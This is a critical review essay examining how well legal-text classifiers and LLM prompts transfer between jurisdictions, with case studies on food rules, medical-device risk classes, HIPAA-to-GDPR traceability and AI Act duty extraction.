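The researchers separated the results by country only for the fine-tuned models, so the prompted model's performance on US text alone is unknown. *Enhancing Legal Compliance and Regulation Analysis with Large Language Models* (Hassaniahari, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, gives the full comparison. The last row below is calculated from the number of relevant sentences in each sample.

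| Model | Canada, precision | Canada, recall | US, precision | US, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Flagging every sentence | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Hassani and colleagues conclude that their method works equally well on US regulations, "if not better". The last row makes that hard to accept for precision. The scores appear to be for the overall label, since they are close to the results for that label on the full test set. Of the 50 US sentences, 40 were relevant, so a program that flagged all 50 would have an F1 of 0.89, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.88 on the same sentences.

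GPT-4o may have raised false alarms more often on US text than on Canadian text. The scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 22 of the 166 irrelevant Canadian sentences, or 13%, and about four of the ten irrelevant US ones. At that US error rate, its precision would be about 0.7 on a US text with the same share of relevant sentences as the Canadian sample. Ten sentences are too few to establish that the error rate was higher or to support the claim that precision improved.

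Recall is better evidence because it doesn't depend on prevalence, and it fell by only two points for each model. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the countries, but their test compared 20 training runs on the same 50 US sentences, so it accounts for randomness in training but not in the sampling of sentences. With 40 relevant sentences, a measured recall of 86% is compatible with a true recall of about 72% to 94%.

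### Why recall may have held up

Every sentence in the experiment was in English, which may account for much of the result. Canada also publishes its federal regulations in French, with equal legal force, so anyone with the trained models could run them on the French text of the same provisions. Because only the language would change, this test would show how much of the success depends on English.

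Similar drafting probably matters less. The FDA material varied in style, as it included an egg-safety rule, a document on nutrient claims, a page about packaging for irradiated food and guidance for industry. Content labels also don't depend on whether the drafter wrote "must" or "shall". Subject matter may have helped more than style, since the training data and one of the US sources both covered eggs. Hassani and colleagues had kept eggs out of the Canadian half of the test.

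The labels also don't record whether a text is legally binding. FDA guidance generally doesn't bind companies, so a list of legal duties would have to leave it out.

Physical quantities are the explanation that best fits the sample. Of the 40 relevant US sentences, 32 had the mass label, probably because rules on nutrient claims set limits in grams and milligrams. In the Canadian sample, 65 of 184 had it. The units and wording may differ between the countries, which is input shift, but weight means the same thing in both legal systems, so there is no definition shift. The concentration on mass also limits the result, because only one US sentence mentioned temperature, the company's original interest, and none had the labels for size, colour, firmness, pathogens or water content.

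Categories with a stable meaning were not always easy to find. On the combined test set, the fine-tuned GPT-4o found 89% of the temperature sentences and 87% of the time constraints, but only 72% of the mass sentences. It found 93% of the sentences about data that businesses must collect or retain (excluding the contents of product labels), a higher share than for any physical quantity.

International standards may also have contributed. The Codex Alimentarius, a set of food standards developed by the UN's food and health agencies since 1963, contains 237 commodity standards, 87 guidelines and 57 codes of practice. National regulators adapt its texts to local conditions, so Canadian and US provisions may resemble each other because both draw on it. Hassani and colleagues mention the Codex only to illustrate the volume of regulatory text. Checking whether the models did better on provisions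 derived from the Codex would show whether a shared source matters, and therefore how far the result might extend to laws without one.

The experiment varied none of these factors separately. It supports the fairly narrow conclusion that an English-language classifier trained to find weights and label contents can keep most of its recall across one border. The performance of a classifier for health-privacy duties fell sharply when researchers applied it to European instead of American law, so the food result is a poor guide to how well duty classifiers transfer in general.

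### Three procedures for assigning a risk class

Medical-device regulators in the US, the EU and China all sort devices into risk classes, which determine what a manufacturer has to do before and after selling a device. The EU assigns devices to Class I, IIa, IIb or III using 22 written rules about characteristics such as invasiveness and duration of use. The US and China both use Classes I, II and III. To classify a device, the US relies heavily on precedent, asking whether a substantially equivalent device is already on the market, while China matches the device to an entry in a catalogue.

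Han and Ceross studied 141,942 device records, so their models classified products rather than legal provisions. The study is still relevant to AI duties because many of them also depend on a risk tier. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the device, and that requirement depends largely on the device's class.

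Han and Ceross derived seven factors from the EU rules: whether a device is implantable, surgically invasive, powered ("active"), sterile, reusable, able to measure something, or meant for more than 30 days of use. For each regime, they trained a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) to predict a device's class from its description. They then added the seven factors and recorded how much F1 improved. A large improvement in China or the US would suggest that EU risk concepts also matter there.

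The main difficulty was extracting the factors from the records. For EU devices, the researchers inferred them from the classification rule in the database, which almost reveals the answer. For Chinese devices they used catalogue codes and keywords, and for US devices only keywords such as "stent" and "catheter". To check the extraction, annotators labelled 450 devices by hand, 150 per regime. The descriptions of EU devices average 36 characters, and annotators could not decide 52% of the factors from them, compared with 15% for China and 20% for the US. Measured against the hand labels, the extraction had an F1 of 0.42 for the EU, 0.64 for China and 0.68 for the US.

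Han and Ceross therefore repeated the experiment with a symmetric pipeline, which extracts every factor in every regime by keyword matching alone. They treat this as their main result because the pipeline uses no regime-specific codes or rules.

| Regime | F1 from description alone | Gain, symmetric pipeline | Gain, separate method for each regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 0.847 | +0.006 | +0.192 |
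| China | 0.822 | +0.004 | +0.024 |
| US | 0.894 | +0.003 | +0.006 |

They conclude that at most a marginal signal crosses borders. The EU row weakens this conclusion. The seven factors come from the EU's own rules, yet under the symmetric pipeline they improved the prediction of EU classes by only 0.006. Either the keywords failed to capture the concepts, or they repeated words already in the description given to the model. Either way, the gain abroad would have been tiny even if the concepts carried over perfectly.

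A second experiment suggests the same thing. Han and Ceross built sets of factors from the Chinese catalogue and the US product codes, again with a separate extraction method for each regime. In China, the Chinese factors improved predictions by 0.021 and the EU factors by 0.023. In the US, the local factors improved them by 0.008 and the EU factors by 0.007. The EU factors thus did about as well in each country as the country's own, and no set of factors added much to what the descriptions already provided. Transfer to the EU was weaker, since the Chinese factors added 0.004 there and the US factors slightly lowered the score.

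Some of the Chinese gain is probably real. When the researchers switched to a multilingual text model and controlled for device type, the EU factors still added 0.016, compared with only 0.004 using the original text features and the same control. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how the model represents text, and the results don't establish how much Chinese classifications reflect the EU's approach to risk.

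### The failure on Class I

A model that Han and Ceross trained on US and Chinese devices performed poorly on EU devices, with the EU's two middle classes merged into one. Its macro-averaged F1 was 0.384, and its F1 on Class I, the lowest-risk class, was 0.001. It put 9,615 of the 9,819 EU Class I devices in Class II.

Their preferred explanation is that the regimes define Class I in opposite ways. In the EU, Class I contains any device that no rule places in a higher class. In the US and China, a device is in Class I because a product code or catalogue entry puts it there. A model trained on those entries has learned what the listed devices look like, but it cannot represent the fact that none of the 22 EU rules applied.

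Class I was also much more common in the EU data, at 44% of devices against about 2% in the US and Chinese data. To rule out this label shift as the cause, the researchers cut the EU Class I devices in the test set from 9,819 to 325, and the F1 stayed at zero. But removing devices from a test set doesn't change the model's predictions for the rest, so a model that recognises almost no Class I devices will score near zero however many there are. A proper test would add more Class I devices to the training data. Training did give extra weight to rare classes, which makes label shift a less likely cause but doesn't exclude it.

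The way the US devices were selected may be part of the problem. The US data consist of devices that went through premarket clearance or approval, and US law exempts most Class I devices from both. The 1,373 American Class I devices in the data are therefore exceptions, and the data include few ordinary low-risk American products. The coding of the factors also matters. Han and Ceross gave non-invasive EU devices under Rule 1 a value of one for "reusable" and zero for everything else, and 98% of EU Class I devices had roughly that profile. Zero was also the default when a record gave too little information, so the model could not distinguish a harmless device from a badly described one.

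The difference in language explains little of the collapse. The original text features were short sequences of characters, which Chinese and European descriptions barely share. Replacing them with multilingual features raised the overall score from 0.431 to 0.494 in a separate run, but the F1 on Class I stayed below 0.03.

Performance on the other classes was more encouraging. Without Class I, the macro-averaged F1 rose to 0.745, the average of 0.969 for Class II and 0.522 for Class III. The Class II score is less impressive than it looks, because 97% of the remaining devices were in Class II and a program that put every device there would score 0.983 on that class. That program would score zero on Class III, however, so the 0.522 suggests that the model had learned something about high risk that also applies in the EU. This fits the study's finding that being implantable was the strongest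 predictor of a device's class in all three regimes.

### Tiers with the same name

The regimes therefore seem to agree on what makes a device dangerous, at least for implants, but a shared label such as "Class I" is almost useless for matching devices across borders. The same caution applies to AI laws that use terms such as "high-risk". A mapping tool that pairs two tiers because they have the same name would assign a company duties from the wrong tier. To match tiers properly, someone has to compare their criteria and check whether either is a default category for whatever the other tiers don't cover.

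Words that mark a rule as binding cause similar trouble. Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025), in *Standard Applicability Judgment and Cross-jurisdictional Reasoning*, built a system that searches Chinese and US device standards and labels each one mandatory, recommended or not applicable to a given product. They prompted its language model to treat "shall" as a sign that a standard is mandatory. On 105 devices, the system's top five results included at least one correct standard 87% of the time, and 71% of its applicability labels were correct.

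The system made errors on both countries' rules in Han and colleagues' example of a vacuum blood-collection tube. It labelled three Chinese standards mandatory, but two of them have "/T" in their numbers, which in China marks a standard as recommended. US regulations list vacuum sample tubes as Class II devices (21 CFR 862.1675), but the system missed this and found only a rule on glucose tests and an international standard on glucose meters. Han and colleagues interpreted the failed search as a real difference between the two countries.

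### Concepts that travel and concepts that regulators make

Transfer depends on what a reader needs to know to apply a label correctly. Some labels require only the sentence or the product, but others require knowledge of the legal system, which a classifier trained elsewhere hasn't learned.

| Concept | What decides whether it applies |
|---|---|
| Weight of a food | The sentence itself |
| Implantable device | The device and its intended use |
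| Use for more than 30 days | The intended use, plus a cut-off chosen by the EU |
| EU Class I | All 22 EU rules, none of which places the device higher |
| US Class I | The device's entry in the US system |
| Mandatory standard | The standard's legal status in that country |

The 30-day factor combines both kinds in a single phrase. Days are the same everywhere, but a regulator chose the number 30, and another could choose 60. AI laws do this too, such as when they set a threshold of computing power or list the events that count as an incident. A transferred classifier could reasonably extract the quantity and the number from a foreign provision, but deciding which legal category they lead to requires the foreign law's definitions.

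Models can also make mistakes with physical concepts, as GPT-4o did when it missed more than a quarter of the sentences about mass. More training examples or a better model can fix such errors. But when a regulator created the category, more examples from the source jurisdiction could increase errors, because the model would become more confident in a definition that the target jurisdiction doesn't use.

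## From American health privacy rules to European data protection

Fine-tuned classifiers kept most of their recall when moved from Canadian to US food rules, but a classifier called Kashif lost most of its recall when moved from HIPAA to the GDPR. *Classifier or Prompt* (Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2025) trained Kashif to link software requirements to HIPAA provisions. Kashif found 67% of the true links in HIPAA documents it had not seen. On the GDPR documents it found only 15%, while a prompted GPT-4o found 84%.

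A large part of the drop probably comes from the European test being harder rather than from the change of jurisdiction. Another method, which was not trained on links to either law, scored lower on the GDPR by almost as much.

### Linking software to law

In legal requirements traceability, an engineer decides which legal provisions bear on each requirement a system must meet. In one of Etezadi and colleagues' examples, a user wants "to stop receiving notifications". That requirement links to the right to withdraw consent, although it doesn't mention "consent".

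This task is closer to mapping than to detection, because the provisions are given and the difficulty is in matching two texts with different vocabularies. It matches software specifications to laws rather than one law to another, but it could still help with mapping between legal systems. If one requirement links to a provision in each of two laws, those two provisions may be counterparts.

### How Kashif scores a pair

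Kashif starts from a sentence transformer, a model that turns a whole sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings should get embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this for a requirement u and a provision v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Suppose the requirement is "The system shall log users out after ten idle minutes" and the provision is HIPAA's rule on automatic logoff. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three invented numbers for each text. Let the requirement's embedding be u = (2, 1, 2) and the provision's be v = (2, 2, −1). Both vectors have length 3, so their cosine similarity is (4 + 2 − 2) / 9 = 0.44. Kashif predicts a link only above 0.5, so it would miss this one.

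Fine-tuning corrects such mistakes. The training data contain every possible pair of requirement and provision, with a target similarity of 1 for linked pairs and 0 for the rest. If the penalty is the squared distance from the target, the penalty for this pair is (1 − 0.44)², or about 0.31. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the penalty, and this might move v to (2, 2, 1). The similarity is then 8/9, or 0.89, and Kashif predicts the link. Training also pushes unlinked pairs apart. Because the model uses the same weights for all texts, each adjustment also moves the embeddings of provisions it has never seen, including those of a foreign law, and transfer depends on these changes being helpful.

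Etezadi and colleagues compared 38 ready-made sentence transformers before choosing one. The model at the top of the general leaderboard ranked only 16th on HIPAA. The best performer was multilingual, which would be convenient for laws in other languages.

Of the four ways tried for setting the threshold, a fixed value of 0.5 had the best F2. Cutting at the largest gap in each requirement's scores gave 80% recall but only 8% precision.

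### Which model each score belongs to

| | HIPAA test | GDPR test |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Nine, all from healthcare | Four, from other fields |
| Provisions | 10 | 26 |
| Requirements tested | 827 | 290 |
| True links | 165 | 251 |
| Links Kashif found | 111 | 36 |
| False alarms | 114 | 330 |
| Recall | 67.3% | 15.0% |
| F2 | 62.7% | 13.5% |

The HIPAA scores come from testing Kashif on each of nine documents after training it on the other eight. The team left out a tenth document because it held more than half of all the requirements. The version with the fixed threshold had an F2 of 62.7%. That figure is probably slightly too high, since the researchers chose this version based on these same scores and chose the sentence transformer using the whole dataset.

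The paper gives Kashif's lead over the best earlier method as 21, 23 or 34 points in different places. The results table supports a lead of about 22 points, because the best earlier method, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, scored 41.0%. The 34-point figure matches the gap between Kashif and its weakest version. The conference abstract of *Classifier or Prompt* gives 21.

Even on HIPAA, Kashif was much better at finding links to the provision on audit controls, which covers logging, than to most other provisions. It found 51 of that provision's 53 links, which made up nearly half of all the links it correctly identified. Its recall on the other nine provisions combined was 54%.

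The results table shows that Kashif reached 15% recall on the GDPR after fine-tuning on HIPAA, although the paper's introduction attributes that figure to the base model "without additional fine-tuning". The untuned model found only three of the 251 links, partly because its similarity scores rarely rose above the threshold of 0.5. It flagged 23 pairs, and its precision of 13% was no worse than Kashif's 10%.

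The GDPR dataset has 310 requirements, but the team set 20 aside as examples for the prompt and scored every method on the other 290.

Kashif retained some of its ability to find links in the GDPR. It found 36, three times the 12 or so that picking the same number of pairs at random would have found. On HIPAA, it did about 25 times better than chance.

### What changed besides the law

The GDPR test has many more provisions, as Etezadi and colleagues stress, but that can't directly explain the loss of recall, because Kashif scores each pair separately against a fixed threshold. Adding a provision leaves every other pair's score unchanged. More provisions create more opportunities for false alarms, but the false-alarm rate also rose, from 1.4% of unlinked pairs on HIPAA to 4.5% on the GDPR.

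The type of document also changed. All the HIPAA documents contain "shall" requirements, while two of the four GDPR documents contain user stories, which describe what a user wants to do. Recall was 17.5% and 16.9% on the two European documents with "shall" requirements, and 16.3% and 9.3% on the user stories. The user story format may have lowered recall by a few points, but recall was very low even on the "shall" requirements.

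The subject matter changed more. The ten HIPAA provisions are technical security safeguards, such as encryption and unique user IDs, while most of the 26 GDPR provisions concern consent, individual rights and kinds of personal data. Only 51 of the 281 links in the full GDPR dataset go to the four provisions on security and confidentiality, so little of Kashif's training data was relevant to the other 230.

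Definition shift also makes some of the vocabulary misleading. HIPAA's "access control" means keeping unauthorised people out, while the GDPR's "right to access" means letting people see the data held about them. The right to access accounts for 114 of the 281 links, more than any other provision.

Subject matter isn't the whole explanation either. In the document for KeePass, a password manager, at least 31 of the 57 test links concern security or confidentiality, but Kashif found only ten links of any kind. Its recall on familiar subject matter was therefore at most about a third, half its recall on HIPAA. A likely reason is that each HIPAA safeguard names a mechanism, while the GDPR dataset uses broad categories such as "ensuring security", a difference that could also exist between two laws from the same country.

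The best available control is a prompting method that Hey and colleagues published in 2025. It prompts a language model to reason about one pair at a time, without fine-tuning on HIPAA or GDPR links. *TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) measured 57% recall with this method on the large HIPAA document that Kashif's test left out. Etezadi and colleagues measured 14% with their own version on the GDPR documents. The gap is 43 points, compared with 52 for Kashif.

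The comparison is rough because the two teams implemented the method separately, used different HIPAA documents from Kashif's test, and may have used different models. The method also flagged a smaller share of unlinked pairs on the GDPR, so some of the lost recall comes from flagging pairs less readily. Still, its recall was much lower on the GDPR, and training on another jurisdiction's law can't explain the drop because the method wasn't trained in either jurisdiction.

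Etezadi and colleagues did not train Kashif on the GDPR, so its score there after such training is unknown. Their reasons were that the GDPR documents were too small and that HIPAA had already exposed the model to the task and to regulatory terms. Neither reason is convincing. The GDPR documents contain 281 links, more than the 165 in the nine HIPAA documents used to train and test Kashif, and a recall of 15% suggests that exposure to HIPAA was not enough. If GDPR training produced a recall of only 25%, most of the drop would come from the difficulty of the test. If it produced 70%, the failure to transfer would be real, though the difference in subject matter could still be responsible for it.

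### What the structured prompt added

The team's second method, RICE_LRT, is a GPT-4o prompt that explains the task, lists all 26 provisions with descriptions, and gives five example requirements from the same document, each with its correct links and the reasons for those links. The prompt also tells the model to consider indirect connections, favour recall over precision, and choose at least one provision for every requirement.

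The table compares its average scores across the four GDPR documents with those of other methods. The second row is calculated from the label counts for all 310 requirements.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kashif | 9.9% | 15.0% | 13.5% |
| Attaching "right to access" to everything | 35% | 39% | 38% |
| Best of four plain prompts, GPT-4o | 8.7% | 55.8% | 26.6% |
| Structured prompt, GPT-4o | 29.4% | 83.9% | 61.1% |

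The second row is a reason for caution about this dataset, because a program that links one provision to every requirement without reading the text would score higher on F2 than Kashif and all four plain prompts. The structured prompt clearly beats this program overall, but it leads by only 66% to 61% on the ScrumAlliance document, where 57 of 97 requirements link to the right to access.

With the structured prompt, the model suggested an average of 9.5% of the provisions for each requirement, or about two and a half out of 26. An analyst would check roughly 700 suggestions instead of 7,540 pairs. However, the suggestions omit 40 of the 251 true links, and to find those the analyst would have to go back to the provisions that the model rejected.

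The instruction to choose at least one provision also has a drawback. The model linked only 16 of the 290 requirements to exactly the right set of provisions, while Kashif got 75 right, mostly by correctly predicting that no provision applied. A company that wants to know whether a law affects a feature at all would get little help from a model that must always choose a provision.

GPT-4o also misinterpreted the word "access". One KeePass requirement is that a database stays locked unless the user has the key file. The model linked this to the right to access because the key file is needed to gain access, while the human label was security alone. Etezadi and colleagues suggest that such extra links can still be informative, but here the model seems to have confused access control with a person's right to their data.

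The comparison between classifier and prompt is uneven, because GPT-4o received five labelled GDPR examples per document and Kashif received none. The examples also show GPT-4o how these annotators use a category, which matters when one category is so common. The F2 was still 56.5% with two examples instead of five, so most of the advantage doesn't depend on the number of examples. The team did not report a run without examples, and left the question of which parts of the prompt matter to other studies.

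### Whether GPT-4o had already read the GDPR

GPT-4o was almost certainly trained on the GDPR and a great deal of commentary on it. Kashif's base model is much smaller and had probably learned far less about the regulation. The prompt's success might therefore be due more to GPT-4o's familiarity with a well-known law than to an ability to handle an unfamiliar one.

Language models are much more familiar with some laws than others. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three freely available models which article governs a given matter. They named the right article 94 to 100% of the time for the GDPR, but only 6.5 to 40% of the time for the Saudi data protection law. Asking in Arabic instead of English made no consistent difference. Usage limits cut the experiment to 372 of 720 planned answers, and one model gave only 55, but the gap between the two laws is too wide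 for the missing answers to matter much.

The models also cited counterparts that don't exist. Some of Alrajeh's questions asked for a nonexistent article, such as one granting a right that the GDPR contains and the Saudi law lacks. The models correctly declined 89% of these trick questions about the GDPR but only 50% of those about the Saudi law. They stated a confidence of at least 0.8 for over 90% of all their wrong citations. A mapping tool built on such a model could report a matching duty where the other country has none, and its confidence score would not reveal the error.

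Etezadi and colleagues' test was easier in one respect, because the prompt described the provisions, so GPT-4o didn't have to rely on its training for their content. Their results also show that having the law in the training data is not enough. With the four plain prompts, the same model's recall ranged from 14 to 56%. If training on the GDPR helped, it did so only with the longer instructions or the examples.

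*TraceLLM* provides a second check. Alturayeif and colleagues also ran the structured prompt on their HIPAA document, which has 1,064 requirements and the same ten provisions. Recall was 81%, close to the 84% on the GDPR. Precision was only 8%, mostly because of label shift. True links make up about 1% of the pairs in the HIPAA document, compared with 3% in the GDPR test. The published figures imply that the prompt wrongly flagged about 7% of unlinked pairs on both laws, so a larger share of the pairs it flagged on HIPAA were wrong.

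The prompt behaved almost identically on an American and a European law. This is encouraging for transfer, but it can't settle whether the results depend on the model having seen the laws in training, because HIPAA is famous too and was probably in the training data. The next test could use a statute passed after the model's training ended, with the text supplied in the prompt. Many AI laws are new enough to qualify. A fictional statute with familiar headings and altered definitions would be a harder test, since a model relying on memory would apply the original definitions.

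Alturayeif and colleagues' own prompt reached an F2 of 69% on the HIPAA document, with 84% recall and 41% precision. They had developed it on requirements for a NASA instrument and changed only the description of the domain, the documents and the relation between them. They ran it on GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, and included one linked and one unlinked pair as examples. Without examples, the F2 was 62%. A careful prompt can therefore work on text very different from the kind it was developed on, although the researchers still recommend human review.

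Both teams ran their prompts on models from 2024. A current frontier model would probably miss fewer links, but there doesn't seem to be a published rerun of the HIPAA-to-GDPR comparison with one. The closest newer work is by Nair and Anish, who used a GPT-5 prompt developed for one EU law on another. Their system flags clauses and also writes software requirements directly from them, with the legal source attached to each. Human raters gave these requirements about 4.5 out of 5 for completeness but only 3.7 for correctness on the GDPR and 3.5 on the AI Act. Generating requirements this way avoids some of the matching problem for new software, but doesn't help a company that needs to check an existing product against a new law.

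### A test that would isolate jurisdiction

A fair test would hold the subject, the number of provisions and the software documents constant. Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, is a good choice for comparison with the GDPR because it covers many of the same topics. Researchers could choose, say, 12 topics that both laws regulate, such as correction, deletion and consent, and have the same annotators link one set of requirements to both. Using English versions of both laws would keep language constant, and a separate run on the Portuguese original would show the effect of language.

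The requirements should come from a source independent of both laws. *Simplifying Requirements Engineering in the Context of the LGPD* (2026) describes a system that generates user stories from the Brazilian rules, but these stories would probably repeat the rules' wording and make the Brazilian half too easy. *Comparing and Conceptualizing Data Protection Requirements Worldwide for Privacy Regulatory Compliance* (2026) is a more neutral source, with user stories meant to help data protection experts in any jurisdiction.

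The researchers would then train one copy of Kashif on GDPR links and another on the same number of LGPD links. They would test both copies on both laws, using documents that neither had seen. The recall figures below are invented.

| | Tested on the GDPR | Tested on the LGPD |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the GDPR | 70% | 50% |
| Trained on the LGPD | 55% | 60% |

Someone who ran only the top row would report a 20-point loss. Comparing the two models on the same law gives a better estimate. Foreign training lowers the score by 15 points on the GDPR (70 − 55) and 10 on the LGPD (60 − 50), an average of 12.5. The remaining 7.5 points arise because the Brazilian test is harder for both models. Etezadi and colleagues ran only the equivalent of the top row, with different documents and subjects in each cell.

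The test would need a reasonable number of links. With 250 per law, a recall of 60% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so a loss of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. The researchers should also report how well each model ranks the provisions without applying a threshold. Otherwise, a model that still ranks the right provision first but gives it a score just below the threshold, such as 0.45, would look as if it had learned nothing.

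## From the EU AI Act to two other EU digital laws

A prompt written for one law can lose accuracy on another even when the same legislature wrote both in the same language. *Lost in EU Regulation?* (Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts duties from the AI Act. The researchers also ran it on the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and other intermediaries. Most of the examples in their prompts came from the AI Act. The system recognised duties about equally well in all three laws, but it scored much lower on the GDPR at identifying who must act and under what conditions.

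These are all EU laws, so the experiment gives some idea of how much a prompt's performance can drop when it is applied to a different law in the same jurisdiction. But the drop on the GDPR is hard to interpret, because almost all of it comes from cases in which two experts disagreed about whether the system was right.

### From statute to graph

The first of the system's four stages takes each law from the EU's legal database, which already divides the text into paragraphs, and keeps sentences containing "shall", "must", "should", "has" or "have to" as candidates. This stage misses duties worded in other ways, and the team didn't measure how many. The same four researchers returned to the AI Act in a journal study, *Approaching the AI Act... with AI* (Galli, Dal Pont and colleagues, 2026), where they compared selected provisions with the French and German versions and found no substantial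 omissions.

The second stage filters the candidates. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, classifies each sentence in context as an obligation, a prohibition, a definition, an entitlement, an authorisation, a constitutive statement or something else. A constitutive statement creates a body or a legal status, as in "The Board shall be composed of one representative per Member State."

Only obligations and prohibitions go on to the third stage, so the filter discards rights. This loses more on the GDPR, where the model labelled 23 sentences as entitlements, than on the much longer AI Act, where it labelled 11. Some of these rights create work for companies. For example, a company has to respond when a person exercises their right of access, even if the sentence granting that right doesn't mention a duty.

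The third stage splits each duty into six elements:

- the addressee
- the predicate, meaning the action or state required
- the target, or whatever the action or state concerns
- specifications, such as standards, methods and times
- pre-conditions, including exceptions
- the beneficiary

The prompt supplies the surrounding text and any provisions of the same law that the sentence cites. The model also records whether each element came from the sentence, the surrounding text, a cited provision or its own background knowledge. In early runs, this reduced the number of invented answers.

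The model extracted two duties from a single sentence, Article 61(2) of the AI Act, which requires that the consent of people who take part in real-world tests of an AI system "shall be dated and documented" and that they receive a copy. For the first duty, the model gave the addressee as the provider or its legal representative and marked this as background knowledge, since the sentence names no addressee. It gave the pre-condition as the rule that subjects must consent before the test. Reviewers could disagree about that answer, because obtaining consent is a separate duty, but consent must exist before anyone can date it.

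The fourth stage builds a graph in which each duty links an addressee to a beneficiary. Small language models group variants such as "prospective provider" under "provider", so that a user can search for all of one party's duties. This grouping is convenient within the AI Act, the only law for which the team presents a graph, but it would be riskier across laws, because providers in the DSA are companies offering services such as hosting. A graph that merged the two kinds of provider because they share a name could assign AI developers' duties to web hosts.

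### Duties to act and duties of state

Dal Pont and colleagues also take from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright a distinction between duties to act and duties of state. A duty to act requires someone to do something, such as keep a record, while a duty of state requires a thing to have some quality, often without specifying who is responsible.

A clear example from the AI Act is Article 15, under which high-risk systems "shall be resilient" against outsiders who try to alter them (European Commission, *Article 15*). As with the human-oversight rule in Article 14, only Article 16 makes the provider responsible. Point (a) of Article 16 covers all the requirements of Section 2, which includes Article 15 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 16*).

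Passive verbs can also hide the addressee of a duty to act. Article 15(3) says that accuracy levels "shall be declared in the accompanying instructions of use", but not who must declare them. Article 16 is the one provision that names the provider, and the system doesn't add it to the prompt because Article 15 doesn't cite it. The model has to rely on its training to identify the provider.

The GDPR also contains duties of state. Under Article 5(1) of its official text, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), personal data shall be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible, so here the prompt does include the addressee. But a single label can't describe all of Article 5(1), because it also contains a passive duty to act ("every reasonable step must be taken" to fix inaccurate data) and a statement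 about when archiving counts as compatible with the original purpose.

Galli and colleagues count 754 duties to act and 108 duties of state in the AI Act, so about one duty in eight is a duty of state. These include many of the design requirements for high-risk systems, which an AI developer needs to know about.

Even experts can misidentify the responsible party when a rule leaves it unstated. Article 14 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks. Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting this requirement, although Article 14 lets providers leave some measures for deployers to carry out. Dal Pont and colleagues, however, suggest that the responsible party is the deployer.

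The addressee matters a great deal because most of the AI Act's duties aren't addressed to companies. In Galli and colleagues' table, 146 duties fall on the European Commission (136 in the abstract), 125 on the three listed kinds of provider and 20 on deployers. If the addressee field is unreliable, a company has to read through hundreds of duties on public bodies to find its own.

None of the six elements is meant to record the date from which a duty applies. The Article 16 page gives that date as 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Those dates come from Article 113, which Article 16 doesn't cite. A list of duties extracted today could be correct in every field and still present the Article 16 duties as current.

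### The scores on three laws

Four legal experts who had not worked on the system checked a random sample of 30 sentences from each law, and two experts read each sentence. Filtering accuracy was 0.86 on the AI Act and 0.83 on each of the other laws, a difference of one sentence in 30.

These scores are less impressive than they sound because most candidates are duties anyway. The model labelled 603 of the 729 AI Act candidates as obligations. If those labels are roughly right, a program that called every candidate an obligation would be correct about 83% of the time. On the DSA it would be correct about 79% of the time, and on the GDPR 76%. (The published totals for the GDPR and the DSA are swapped. The counts by class add up to 423 for the GDPR and 499 for the DSA.)

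The scores for the separate elements vary much more. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracy and agreement rates, which fit a sample of 31 GDPR duties. A sentence can contain more than one duty, so the samples are slightly larger than 30.

| Element | AI Act | DSA | GDPR | GDPR errors | Errors where the experts split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act or state | >0.99 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 5 | 5 |
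| Addressee | >0.99 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 8 | 7 |
| Predicate | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 4 | 4 |
| Target | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 7 | 7 |
| Specifications | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 12 | 12 |
| Pre-conditions | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 17 | 16 |
| Beneficiary | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 7 | 7 |

Dal Pont and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the best and worst cases: 0.90 to 1.00 for telling acts from states in the AI Act, and 0.29 to 0.62 for pre-conditions in the GDPR. The same method gives 0.74 to 0.95 for pre-conditions in the AI Act, so an unlucky choice of sentences probably doesn't explain the gap between the two laws. The intervals for filtering, however, overlap almost completely, at about 0.70 to 0.95 for the AI Act and 0.66 to 0.93 for the GDPR.

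The team had expected the AI Act to be harder because lawyers often find it more complex than the GDPR. It attributes the result mainly to the prompts, which included examples from the AI Act. The model's familiarity with the laws would also have favoured the GDPR. Meta's training data for Llama 3.3 ends in December 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act, although drafts had been public since 2021. The GDPR had been available for seven years by then. If the prompts are the cause, their examples mattered more than what the model had learned about the GDPR.

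### Disagreement counted as error

The scoring rule makes that explanation difficult to confirm. An answer counted as correct only if both experts accepted it, so every disagreement between them counted as an error by the model. For GDPR pre-conditions, both experts accepted the model's answer on 14 of 31 duties, both rejected it on one, and they disagreed on the other 16. The model's accuracy could therefore be anything from 45% to 97%, depending on which expert was right in those 16 cases.

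Across all seven rows of the table, both experts rejected the model's answer twice on the GDPR, four times on the AI Act and eight times on the DSA. By that measure, the GDPR was the easiest of the three laws. A split between the experts carries some information, because they are more likely to disagree about a doubtful answer than about a plainly good one. But the drop from 0.89 to 0.45 doesn't measure how much accuracy the model lost.

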